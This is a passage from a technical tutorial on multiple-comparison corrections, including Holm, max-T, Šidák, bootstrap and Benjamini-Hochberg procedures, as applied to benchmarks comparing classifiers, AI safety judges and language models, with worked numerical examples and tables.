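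This generality means that the Holm procedure cannot use the correlation between tests. If five classifiers were exact copies of one another, there would be only one comparison, but the procedure would still require a p-value of 0.01, so the familywise error rate would be 1% instead of 5%. With independent tests the loss is negligible, because five true null hypotheses tested at 0.01 give at least one false positive 4.9% of the time. Holm also gives slightly higher thresholds for independent tests, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*k*) with *k* hypotheses left, but they would not change any decision in the example.

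Comparisons with a shared reference fall between these extremes. Holm compared his procedure with a refined version of Dunnett's test, which accounts for the correlation created by a shared control group. With nine treatments, one control and four observations in each group, the most extreme difference must reach 2.71 standard errors under Holm's procedure and 2.54 under the refined Dunnett test. For the last comparison, both require 1.70. Holm considered the difference in power small in most cases, though a 7% higher threshold can change a close result. Max-T also uses this correlation, and on some real data, differences are significant under max-T but not under Holm's procedure.

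The loss of power may be acceptable when there are few tests. *Toward AI epidemiology* corrects only two tests and describes Holm as mildly conservative because the two alignment scores it analyses are probably positively correlated. Even if the two tests were identical, the family-wise error rate would only fall from 5% to 2.5%.

### Confidence intervals

Holm's adjusted p-values do not show how large a difference is, which readers usually want to know. The ordinary 95% intervals do not match the procedure's decisions. X has a p-value of 0.020, so its pointwise interval excludes zero, but the difference is not significant after Holm's correction. *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (2026), which compares classifiers applied to brain recordings, reports Holm-adjusted p-values next to AUC intervals and labels the intervals "pointwise". Without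 that label, readers could easily assume that a difference whose interval excludes zero is significant after correction.

Bonferroni does have matching confidence intervals. With five comparisons, each interval has 99% coverage instead of 95%. By the union bound, the chance that all five contain their true values is then at least 95%, so they are called simultaneous intervals.

Holm's procedure gives no such simple result. A confidence interval contains all the values that a test would not reject, and Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls constructing it this way inverting the test. To invert Holm's procedure, a researcher would propose a true value for every difference at once and check whether the procedure rejects any of them. The first step, which uses the threshold α/*m*, is enough to determine this. The later, easier thresholds have no effect, so the resulting confidence region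 is no smaller than Bonferroni's, as Holm pointed out.

Two 2008 papers, one by Strassburger and Bretz and the other Guilbaud's *Simultaneous Confidence Regions Corresponding to Holm's Step-Down Procedure and Other Closed-Testing Procedures*, give intervals that do match Holm's decisions. The weakness of these intervals is easiest to see with one-sided tests. Suppose the five p-values come from tests of whether each classifier beats the reference, and every AUC difference has a standard error of 0.03.

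| Classifier | AUC difference | Bonferroni lower bound | Holm-compatible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0 |
| W | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0 |
| X | 0.062 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Y | 0.056 | −0.013 | −0.007 |
| Z | 0.024 | −0.046 | −0.040 |

For the three classifiers that the Holm procedure does not show to beat the reference, the compatible bounds are tighter than Bonferroni's because they use α/3 instead of α/5. For V and W, the compatible bounds are zero, so they add nothing to the finding that both classifiers beat the reference. V's bound would be zero even if its estimated advantage were 0.30. Bonferroni, however, gives a lower bound of 0.010 for V's advantage.

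The bounds can rise above zero only when the Holm procedure rejects every null hypothesis. Guilbaud thought this drawback would be hard to overcome. He later extended the approach to Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures in *Simultaneous confidence regions for closed tests, including Holm-, Hochberg-, and Hommel-related procedures* (2012).

This happens because Holm passes a rejected hypothesis's whole share of α to the remaining hypotheses. *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures* (Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg, 2024) extends an earlier proposal to keep part of that share and use it to raise the bound above zero. An information weight *q* between 0 and 1 controls how much is kept, with results close to Bonferroni's when *q* is near 1 and close to Holm's when it is near 0. The method rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni but can miss some that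 Holm rejects.

The share kept also depends on the units, since it equals *q* raised to the power of the bound being tested. With *q* = 0.5 and a bound of 0.05 in AUC, the procedure would keep 97% of the share and differ little from Bonferroni. Researchers would therefore need a much smaller *q* for AUC differences. *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Group Sequential Test Procedures* (2026) extends the idea to studies that analyse their data in several stages.

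A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency, quoted by Brannath and colleagues, recommends simple conservative intervals such as Bonferroni's. That seems sensible for most benchmarks too, provided the study explains why a difference like W's can count under Holm even though its Bonferroni interval includes zero. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (Westphal and Zapf, 2022) lists intervals that match the test results as an advantage of corrections that, like Bonferroni, use one threshold for all comparisons.

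### What Holm cannot repair

Holm's proof assumes valid p-values. Hemerik defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value has a probability of at most *c* of being *c* or lower, for any number *c*. Suppose a poor approximation gives p-values below 0.01 in 3% of studies where the null hypothesis is true, instead of 1%. With five independent comparisons and no true differences, the familywise error rate would be about 14% instead of 5%. In simulations of medical tests, Westphal and Zapf found that Bonferroni, which relies on the same p-values, can have inflated error rates when samples are small.

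Corrections also depend on the far tail of the distribution, where normal approximations tend to be less accurate. The 400-draw audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05, but the first Holm threshold for 22 comparisons is 0.0023. A correct test would produce about one p-value that small in 400 draws, which is too few to check the test's accuracy at that threshold. In 20,000 draws, it would produce about 45.

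Holm also can't account for comparisons left out of the correction. If a researcher tests 22 classifiers that all equal the reference, keeps the five smallest p-values and applies Holm with *m* = 5, the chance of a false finding is about 20% when the tests are independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Holm to eight "highlighted" comparisons. It leaves the p-values from its tests of individual models uncorrected and calls those tests descriptive. Holm's guarantee holds for the eight comparisons only if the choice to highlight them did not depend on the results. The count is more careful in *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents*, where the Holm adjustment for individual tasks covers 72 contrasts, including some that the appendix tables leave out.

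## How does max-T give intervals that hold for all comparisons at once?

Holm's procedure doesn't account for the correlation between comparisons, and it gives no useful intervals for the differences it finds. Max-T addresses both problems by using the covariances from DeLong's method to calculate how far the most extreme contrast is likely to deviate by chance, then making every interval wide enough to allow for that.

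### Pointwise and simultaneous intervals

If a study reports 22 pointwise 95% intervals and any two contrasts have a correlation of one half, as in the simple case from the first section, the chance that at least one interval excludes its true value is about 44%.

This happens whatever the true differences are, because it depends only on the errors of the estimates. Even if all 22 classifiers differed from the reference, so that no test could produce a false positive, 44% of studies would still report at least one interval that misses the true difference.

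The intervals that miss the true difference also tend to be the ones readers look at first. If all 22 classifiers equal the reference, the interval for the most extreme contrast excludes the true difference of zero in those 44% of studies. Its stated 95% coverage is correct for a contrast chosen in advance, but the most extreme contrast is picked out after seeing the results.

Simultaneous 95% intervals are wider than individual ones, so that all 22 contain their true values in 95% of studies. A reader can therefore pick any contrast after seeing the results and still rely on its interval. If an interval lies entirely below zero and contains the true value, the classifier is worse than the reference. The chance of getting the direction of any claimed difference wrong is therefore at most 5%, which Holm's ordinary two-sided procedure does not guarantee.

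The width of each simultaneous interval depends on the multiplier that replaces the 1.96 used in a pointwise interval. Bonferroni's multiplier for 22 comparisons is 3.05, which is large enough under any correlation between the comparisons but larger than necessary under most.

### The algorithm

Max-T takes its name from the largest of a set of *t* statistics, each of which is an estimate divided by its standard error. For *m* contrasts with a reference classifier, it works as follows:

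1. Calculate each AUC difference *D*ⱼ and its standard error SEⱼ with DeLong's method, and standardise the difference as *t*ⱼ = *D*ⱼ / SEⱼ.
2. Convert the DeLong covariances to correlations: *R*(*j*, *k*) = Cov(*D*ⱼ, *D*ₖ) / (SEⱼ × SEₖ).
3. Draw a vector of *m* numbers from a normal distribution in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlations are those in *R*. Repeat this many times, for example 100,000.
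4. In each draw, record the largest absolute value, *M*.
5. Find the value *c* that *M* stays below in 95% of the draws.
6. Report the interval *D*ⱼ ± *c* × SEⱼ for every contrast.

Suppose the five classifiers V to Z from the previous section have contrasts with correlations of one half. The first three draws might look like this:

| Draw | V | W | X | Y | Z | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
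| 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

Each draw simulates a study in which no classifier differs from the reference. In the second draw, all five numbers are high together, as they would be if the sample of items made the reference look weak. An uncorrected test would find a difference for W in that draw, because 2.2 is above 1.96. Over many draws, the 95% quantile of *M* is about 2.51, which is the multiplier for all five intervals, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni.

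All *m* intervals contain their true differences exactly when the largest standardised error, |*D*ⱼ − true difference| / SEⱼ, is at most *c*. In a large sample, these errors have approximately the distribution in step 3, whatever the true differences are. All the intervals therefore contain their true differences in about 95% of studies. A false positive occurs only when an interval excludes a true difference of zero, so max-T also strongly controls the familywise error rate.

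The same draws give an adjusted p-value:

adjusted *p*ⱼ = the share of draws in which *M* is at least |*t*ⱼ|.

The max-T adjusted p-value for a comparison is the probability that the most extreme of all the contrasts would be at least as large as the one observed for that comparison if no classifier differed from the reference. Apart from ties, it is below 0.05 exactly when the comparison's simultaneous 95% interval excludes zero.

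With 100,000 draws, an adjusted p-value near 0.05 has a Monte Carlo error of about 0.0007. This error matters for classifier W, whose adjusted p-value is 0.050 to three decimal places. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.012 corresponds to a statistic of 2.51, almost exactly the multiplier. Two runs with different random numbers could give different verdicts on W, so researchers should fix the random seed in advance and use more draws for close results. Software can also calculate the quantile by numerical integration. Westphal and Zapf describe this quantile as an equicoordinate quantile of the multivariate normal distribution.

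### How much the correlation saves

The Šidák correction, published in 1967, gives the multiplier that max-T would give if the estimates were uncorrelated. If *m* independent intervals each have coverage of 0.95^(1/*m*), the chance that all of them hold is exactly 95%. With 22 intervals, each needs 99.77% coverage and a multiplier of 3.04, just below Bonferroni's 3.05. Šidák proved that correlation never lowers the joint coverage of two-sided intervals around normal estimates. The correction is therefore safe for contrasts like these, and the max-T multiplier is never larger than Šidák's.

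The multiplier falls substantially only when the contrasts are highly correlated. With 22 contrasts, it is 3.04 when they are uncorrelated, about 2.93 when all the correlations are 0.5, and about 2.49 when they are all 0.9. It would be 1.96 if all the contrasts were identical. A shared reference classifier alone gives a multiplier of about 2.93.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied max-T to a much larger family of 210 intervals. They compared 15 open language models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and each pair has two accuracy gaps, one for prompts without worked examples and one for prompts with two examples.

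| Method | Multiplier for 210 intervals |
|---|---|
| None (pointwise) | 1.960 |
| Max-T | 3.513 |
| Šidák | 3.668 |
| Bonferroni | 3.675 |

Max-T makes the intervals 4.4% narrower than Bonferroni's. To get the same width with Bonferroni, the benchmark would need about 9% more questions. Max-T's multiplier of 3.513 is what about 116 independent comparisons would need, fewer than the 210 gaps being compared. The gaps overlap heavily because each model appears in 14 pairs in each prompt setting. Within a setting, the accuracies of 15 models determine all 105 gaps, so the gaps can vary in at most 14 independent directions.

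The max-T multiplier depends on the data as well as the number of comparisons. Li and Ni compared 11 models on each of three other benchmarks, which gives 110 intervals per benchmark. The multipliers were 3.336, 3.344 and 3.380, whereas the Bonferroni multiplier would be 3.51 for all three.

On benchmarks with model labels shuffled within each question, so that no model could truly be better than another, max-T wrongly found at least one difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of cases. This is compatible with the nominal 5%, given a Monte Carlo error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. A separate simulation of 2,000 benchmarks gave a rate of 4.3%, with an error of 0.5 points. These tests had thousands of questions, though, and the normal approximation is most accurate with large samples.

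One of the researchers' findings requires intervals that all hold at once. Llama-3.2-3B beats Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without worked examples but loses by 16.6 points with two. The claim that the ranking reverses depends on both intervals being right, and the researchers noticed this pair only because its result was striking. Simultaneous intervals account for both the joint claim and the search through all 105 pairs, which pointwise intervals do not.

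With intervals for every pair, a researcher can also put limits on each model's rank. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. A leaderboard with such ranges would make it clear when the model in first place might really be fifth. (This requires intervals for all pairs. Comparisons with a single reference only show which models are above or below the reference.)

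The 95% confidence level applies only to the variation that the correlation matrix describes, which here comes from the choice of questions. Li and Ni held the instruction wordings fixed. When they calculated rank ranges with some wordings and checked them on others, the ranges contained every model's rank in at most two of six splits.

### Twenty-three judges on the same 132 texts

Ray gives a full example with safety classifiers, using a panel of 23 judges that includes open models, closed models and dedicated guardrails. The 132 AgentDojo texts they scored are bare instructions, without the tool calls and earlier messages a deployed classifier would see.

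To get the max-T multiplier, Ray drew 100,000 vectors from the 22-dimensional normal distribution for the contrasts with Gemma-2-9B. Ray then ran Holm's procedure as a robustness check.

No judge was shown to be better than the reference, Gemma-2-9B. The highest AUC in the panel was 0.858, which is 0.045 above Gemma-2-9B's 0.813. A difference that small would count as a finding only if its standard error were below about 0.015, which is unlikely with 35 harmful texts unless the two judges rank them almost identically.

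Under max-T, only Llama-3.1-8B differed significantly from the reference, Gemma-2-9B. Its AUC of 0.660 was the lowest in the panel and 0.153 below Gemma-2-9B's. The simultaneous interval for the difference runs from −0.304 to −0.003, and the adjusted p-value is 0.042. Holm's adjusted p-value is 0.062, so the study has no significant differences under Holm.

The other 21 intervals include zero. Ray also tested for equivalence, and none of the comparisons passed.

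Ray also concludes that model size does not determine the order of the AUCs in this panel. That is true of the estimates, but the corrected comparisons add little support because the only difference they establish is between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

### Why the two methods disagree about Llama

The reported numbers are enough to reconstruct the disagreement approximately. Llama-3.1-8B has the most extreme contrast, so the Holm procedure multiplies its p-value by 22. Dividing the adjusted p-value of 0.062 by 22 gives an unadjusted p-value of about 0.0028, which corresponds to a statistic of 2.99. The standard error is then 0.153 / 2.99, or about 0.051. Half the width of the reported interval is 0.1505, and dividing this by the standard error gives a max-T multiplier of about 2.94.

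| Method | Multiplier | Interval for Llama-3.1-8B | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pointwise) | 1.96 | −0.25 to −0.05 | 0.003 |
| Max-T | 2.94 | −0.304 to −0.003 (reported) | 0.042 (reported) |
| Šidák | 3.04 | −0.309 to 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Bonferroni | 3.05 | −0.309 to 0.003 | 0.062 |

All the table's entries except the two reported ones are approximate, because they were calculated from rounded numbers. Rounding alone could put the max-T multiplier anywhere from about 2.92 to 2.96. Holm's procedure has the same first threshold as Bonferroni, so the last row also shows why Holm rejected nothing.

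Llama's statistic of 2.99 falls between the max-T threshold of 2.94 and the Holm threshold of 3.05. Both methods use the same difference and standard error, and differ only in how much they adjust for the other 21 comparisons. The max-T adjustment is about what 16 independent comparisons would require, while Holm has to allow for the worst possible dependence.

The simple case with equal correlations of one half gives almost the same answer, with a multiplier of 2.93 and an adjusted p-value of about 0.043 for a statistic of 2.99. This suggests that the shared reference accounts for most of max-T's gain here.

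Pairing affected the result much more than the choice of correction did. By a standard approximation, the standard error is about 0.056 for Llama's AUC and about 0.048 for Gemma's. If Ray had treated the two AUCs as independent, the standard error of their difference would have been 0.074 and the test statistic only 2.1, far too small to be significant under any of the corrections.

Both procedures keep the familywise error rate at 5%, provided the researcher chooses between them before seeing the results. It would therefore be valid for a study that chose max-T to report one finding and for a study that chose Holm to report none.

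The 5% error rate holds only if the analysis is chosen before seeing the results. If a researcher runs several analyses and keeps whichever one finds a difference, the error rate is the probability that *any* of them gives a false positive. Two analyses that each have a 5% error rate but err on different samples can together reach nearly 10%. A common example is choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data, which doubles the error rate of a single comparison from 5% to 10%.

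Switching between max-T and Holm is less harmful than this, at least in theory. If Holm rejects any hypothesis, the most extreme statistic is above 3.05 and so also above the max-T multiplier. If the normal approximation were exact, keeping the more favourable of the two results would therefore not raise the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. However, a researcher who is willing to switch corrections is probably also willing to switch to a bootstrap, a one-sided test or another reference classifier, and readers cannot see how many options there were.

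Conversely, a developer who did not want Llama-3.1-8B to look worse could cite Holm and leave out max-T. If someone chooses a method to get a preferred conclusion, the correction no longer constrains that conclusion, whatever its nominal error rate.

Ray reported both p-values and described the finding as "method-specific", which is the right way to present it. A study can avoid this ambiguity by naming the primary method in advance and labelling the other a sensitivity check.

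Other evidence in the same study makes it likely that Llama-3.1-8B is the weaker judge. Ray scored AgentDojo with three versions of the judging prompt, and Llama's AUC was 0.648, 0.574 and 0.499, compared with 0.818, 0.788 and 0.785 for Gemma. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless agent tasks, Llama's AUC was 0.58 and Gemma's was 0.88. Ray treats these results as descriptive and made no corrected comparisons, but the AgentHarm difference is roughly eight standard errors even if the two AUCs are treated as independent, so it would remain significant under any reasonable correction. The difference between 0.042 and 0.062 therefore affects what the AgentDojo analysis can claim by itself, but has little bearing on whether to use Llama-3.1-8B as a judge.

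### Step-down versions

The algorithm above is a single-step procedure because it uses the same multiplier for every contrast. Like Holm, max-T can relax its threshold after each rejection. The step-down version first compares the largest |*t*ⱼ| with the multiplier for all *m* contrasts. If it rejects that hypothesis, it removes the contrast, finds the 95% quantile of the largest absolute value among the remaining contrasts, and compares the next largest |*t*ⱼ| with this lower threshold. It stops at the first statistic that is below its threshold.

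With correlations of one half, the five classifiers give the following thresholds:

| Classifier | Absolute value of *t* | Holm threshold | Step-down max-T threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2.88 | 2.58 | 2.51 |
| W | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| X | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Y | 2.17 | 2.24 | 2.21 |
| Z | 1.25 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

W was borderline in the single-step version but now passes clearly because V is no longer in the comparison. X falls short by only 0.02. The step-down version finds V and W significant, as Holm does, but by a wider margin. Its thresholds are never higher than Holm's or the single-step multiplier, so it rejects every null hypothesis that either method rejects.

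Each contrast's adjusted p-value is the share of draws in which the largest absolute value among that contrast and the remaining ones is at least |*t*ⱼ|. As with Holm, no adjusted p-value can be lower than the one before it.

In Ray's panel the step-down version would have changed very little. Removing Llama-3.1-8B leaves 21 contrasts, which lowers the threshold by only about 0.01.

Li and Ni point out that step-down methods can reject more hypotheses but do not give simultaneous intervals of this simple form, which are the main advantage of max-T. The reason is the same as for Holm. A study that needs to report how large the differences are should use the single-step version of max-T.

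### Bootstrap versions

The normal distribution in step 3 is an approximation, and researchers can replace it with resampling. For AUC contrasts, a bootstrap version draws harmful and harmless items separately from the benchmark, with replacement. Each drawn item keeps its scores from all the classifiers, which preserves the correlations. Westphal and Zapf call this the pairs bootstrap.

For each new set, the researcher recalculates every AUC difference and its standard error. The standardised error is the new difference minus the original one, divided by the new standard error. The largest absolute standardised error across the contrasts takes the place of *M*, and the 95% quantile of these maxima over all the resamples is the multiplier. Omitting the subtraction would let real differences between the classifiers inflate *M* and make the intervals too wide.

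Westfall and Young developed this approach in their 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*, which includes step-down versions. Their argument for strong control relies on subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for any group of true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. A permutation test can violate this condition. Randomly swapping the labels of all the classifiers on each item simulates the case where all the classifiers are equally good. If some are in fact much worse, the shuffled data may give the wrong correlations and variances for the classifiers that really are equal.

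Romano and Wolf (2005) based their step-down method on the weaker condition that removing hypotheses never raises the critical value. A bootstrap that resamples items and subtracts the original differences always meets this condition, because the largest value in a smaller set cannot exceed the largest in the full set. The method still needs enough data for the bootstrap to approximate the true joint distribution.

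Ray used the normal version for the AUC contrasts and a bootstrap with 20,000 resamples for the simultaneous intervals in a separate test with reworded items.

### What happens with few items

Every version of max-T relies on a large sample and can fail when the sample is small. Westphal and Zapf simulated studies that compared ten diagnostic tests with minimum values for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people, respectively, whom a test classifies correctly). They used 10,000 data sets per scenario and aimed for a familywise error rate of 2.5%. In the least favourable scenarios with 100 people, a quarter of them ill, both max-T and Bonferroni had error rates of up to 10%. With 800 or more people, the rates were still around 5%.

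Max-T and Bonferroni failed together because they used the same inaccurate statistics, and a better multiplier cannot correct a standard error that is too small. The worst case required every test to be exactly on the border of acceptability for one measure and perfect on the other, which is rare. In more realistic scenarios, the error rate was below 0.5% for nearly all sample sizes.

The simulations concern proportions rather than AUCs, so their numbers do not carry over directly to Ray's study. But its 35 harmful texts are not many more than the 25 ill people in the smallest scenario. With a sample this small, a slight error in the normal approximation could move a max-T p-value of 0.042 above 0.05.

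For small samples, Westphal and Zapf recommend the pairs bootstrap, which controlled the error rate in all but their smallest samples. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations.

Arawjo chose the package's default methods by simulation. The simulated scores were pass or fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Some had awkward distributions, such as a continuous scale on which 70% of the scores are zero. The simulations varied the correlation between different systems' scores on the same item, and set the true difference between systems at zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. A second set of simulations, for confidence intervals, drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks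 and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value.

Most of the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the bootstrap methods reached the stated coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap held its coverage on continuous scores and ratings but became too conservative as the sample grew.

Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for simultaneous intervals with 15 to 100 items, whatever the type of score. For corrected p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's step-down method, but only with at least 30 items, because the method is unstable with fewer.

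A simple correction does well in this range, plausibly because max-T based on the normal distribution treats estimated standard errors as known. With 30 items and five comparisons, using a *t* distribution to allow for the estimation raises Bonferroni's multiplier from 2.58 to 2.76, while accounting for the correlation from a shared reference lowers the multiplier by only 0.07. A researcher who uses max-T to account for the correlation but ignores the uncertainty in the standard errors therefore gets intervals that are too narrow. Šidák's correction needs no correlation matrix and can be combined with whatever interval works best for a single comparison.

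The advice against the bootstrap is less contradictory than it seems. Westphal and Zapf studied tests against fixed minimum values with 100 or more people, while Arawjo looked at average scores with at most 100 items. The bootstrap also did badly in Westphal and Zapf's smallest samples, so the two sets of results are compatible where their sample sizes overlap.

The evalstats results also call for some caution, because the simulations of simultaneous intervals used 300 repetitions. An observed coverage of 95% therefore has a Monte Carlo error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a bad method but too large to distinguish two good ones in any single scenario. The simulations covered differences in average scores but not AUC.

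The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so the total number of items can be misleading. Ray's benchmark has 132 texts, which is above Arawjo's range, but only 35 of them are harmful, which is well inside it. Under Šidák, the interval for Llama-3.1-8B would barely include zero, so the difference would not be significant, as with Holm.

When a study uses Šidák for the intervals and Romano and Wolf's step-down method for the p-values, a difference can be significant by the p-value even though its interval includes zero, as in the previous section. Researchers who follow both recommendations should state beforehand whether the interval or the p-value will determine significance.

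Li and Ni describe a method that needs no large-sample approximation. If every item's score difference has known limits, such as −1 and 1, a researcher can use betting confidence intervals, whose coverage is guaranteed for any number of independent items, and apply a Bonferroni correction to them. These intervals are wider than max-T intervals. They suit differences in miss rate or accuracy better than differences in AUC, because AUC differences are computed from pairs of items and are not simple averages over independent items.

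## Which comparisons should be corrected together, and is strict correction always right?

The researcher has to choose which comparisons form the family before applying Bonferroni, Holm or max-T, and that choice can matter more than the choice of procedure.

### How the question sets the family

Suppose a benchmark scores ten classifiers, one of which a company already uses. Comparing the other nine with that one gives a family of 9 comparisons, while ranking all ten involves comparing every pair, which gives 45. Using five datasets with two measures on each multiplies either number by ten.

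| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Multiplier | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contrast | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 80% |
| Nine against a reference | 9 | 0.0056 | 2.77 | 51% |
| All pairs | 45 | 0.0011 | 3.26 | 32% |
| Nine against a reference, ten times | 90 | 0.00056 | 3.45 | 26% |
| All pairs, ten times | 450 | 0.00011 | 3.86 | 14% |

The last column is for a true difference that a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time. Going from 9 comparisons to 450 makes the intervals only 39% wider, but it cuts the chance of detection from about a half to one in seven. (Holm and max-T do somewhat better than Bonferroni.)

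A workable rule is that the family contains every comparison the researcher could have announced as the same kind of finding. If a classifier would be called better after winning on any one of five datasets, all five tests belong to the family. If it must win on all five, no correction across datasets is needed, because a false claim requires a false positive on every dataset where the classifier is not better. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) makes the same distinction for drugs. If any of five roughly independent outcomes could earn approval, an ineffective drug has about a 23% chance of passing at least one uncorrected test.

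Researchers can also legitimately shrink the family by asking a narrower question. Arawjo gives the example of testing eight models with the same five prompts, which gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. A researcher who only wants to know which model is best could average each model's scores over the prompts and compare 28 pairs.

### What "highlighted" has to mean

Choosing a narrow family after seeing the results defeats the correction, as in the earlier example of keeping the five smallest of 22 p-values. The same problem arises when a researcher can analyse one question in many ways. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated 48 analyses of whether patients' blood oxygen is associated with complications after surgery. With no true association, at least one analysis gave a false positive in about 70% of data sets of size 100 and 76% of those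 of size 3,000, so more data did not lower the rate. A correction based on the smallest p-value, similar to max-T, kept the rate at 5%, but it has to cover all 48 analyses.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the study that applied Holm to eight "highlighted" comparisons, is a harder case. Its author, Jun Wen Leong, tested monitors that raise an alarm when a safety classifier's scores change, using 20 combinations of four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased or attacked prompts. Most of the highlighted comparisons concern how quickly the monitor reacts. After Holm's correction, seven of the eight were significant, with adjusted p-values below 0.01, and the eighth was not (adjusted p = 0.077).

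Leong registered the design in advance but discloses that these eight comparisons were fixed only after the main results were available. Holm's guarantee requires that the choice of comparisons not depend on the results. If these eight were highlighted because the results made them interesting, the family is every comparison that might have been highlighted. That includes the 190 pairs formed by the 20 combinations, as well as comparisons between monitor settings and between groups of classifiers, since the eight include both kinds.

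Correcting over eight comparisons did not change which differences were significant here. The only nonsignificant comparison had the largest p-value, which Holm multiplies by one, so its uncorrected p-value was also 0.077. Whether the other seven would remain significant in a family of 190 depends on their exact p-values, since the first threshold would be 0.00026. Leong's pairwise permutation tests used 10,000 shuffles and cannot produce a p-value below about 0.0001. In a family of more than 500 comparisons, Holm therefore could not have found any difference significant, however large.

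Leong applied Bonferroni separately to six further comparisons, which address a different question. There is precedent for calling the uncorrected tests of 20 individual models "descriptive". Savitz and Olshan (1998) defended the position stated in their title, *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, but they also thought researchers should use hypothesis tests only infrequently. Their second point matters here because a p-value does more than describe the data. If none of the 20 models had a true effect, we would still expect about one p-value below 0.05. A study meant only to describe its models can report estimates with pointwise intervals and omit the p-values.

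### Primary comparisons and fixed orders

A researcher can exempt the most important comparison from correction by declaring it primary in advance. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) discusses a cancer drug compared with placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for the Karnofsky index, a general measure of how well patients function. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, so nothing is significant. If the researchers had declared the index primary before collecting the data, the 0.007 would have needed no correction.

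Pawitan and Sjölander point out an awkward consequence of this, which is that a second research group given only the Karnofsky data could claim a finding that the first group, with the same numbers, could not. Intentions matter even for a single test. A researcher who plans to double a sample of 100 if the first result is not significant needs a threshold of 2.18 standard errors at both analyses, instead of 1.96. The same applies to a benchmark team that would add prompts after a disappointing result.

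Planning tests in advance does not by itself remove the need for correction. Many textbooks exempt all planned tests, but Frane finds no scientific basis for this. Ten planned tests produce as many false positives as ten unplanned ones, and the primary comparison needs no correction only because it is a single test.

In a benchmark, the primary comparison might be the AUC difference between a new filter and the current one on a single dataset, with other datasets and measures treated as secondary. The researcher can test the secondary comparisons using Holm at 5%, but only if the primary comparison is significant. This keeps the familywise error rate across all the comparisons at or below 5%. If the primary null hypothesis is true, any false positive requires rejecting it first, which has at most a 5% chance. If it is false, only secondary comparisons can produce false positives, and Holm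 limits the chance of any to 5%.

Fixed-order testing extends the idea to a whole list. The researcher declares an order in advance, tests each comparison in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that is not significant. Any false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis on the list, so the probability of at least one false positive is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

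In the Holm example, only Z has a p-value above 0.05, so testing in the order V, W, X, Y, Z gives four findings, compared with Holm's two. Testing Z first gives none. The number of findings equals the number of classifiers listed before Z, so a random order would give two on average, the same as Holm. Fixed-order testing therefore helps only a researcher who can guess which differences will be easiest to detect. Sorting the list by p-value afterwards would be the same as not correcting, which is one reason for registering plans publicly.

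### The false discovery rate

Avoiding even one false finding is a demanding goal when there are hundreds of comparisons. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, counting the share as zero when there are none. Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure for controlling it in 1995:

1. Order the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with *k* × α/*m*.
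3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and reject the null hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values.

| Classifier | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.004 | 0.01 | finding | finding |
| W | 0.012 | 0.02 | finding | finding |
| X | 0.020 | 0.03 | finding | – |
| Y | 0.030 | 0.04 | finding | – |
| Z | 0.21 | 0.05 | – | – |

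An early failure does not stop the procedure. If the p-values for W and X were 0.022 and 0.024, W would miss its threshold but still count as significant, because Y passes further down the list.

In this example, Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the same four differences as uncorrected testing, but the two can disagree. If the benchmark had fifteen more classifiers, all with p-values above 0.05, the first four thresholds would fall to 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg would then accept no differences, while uncorrected testing would still accept four. On real data, the procedure often accepts fewer differences than uncorrected testing but more than strict correction. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) tested a programme for premature infants at eight sites and found significant effects at seven sites without correction,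 six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

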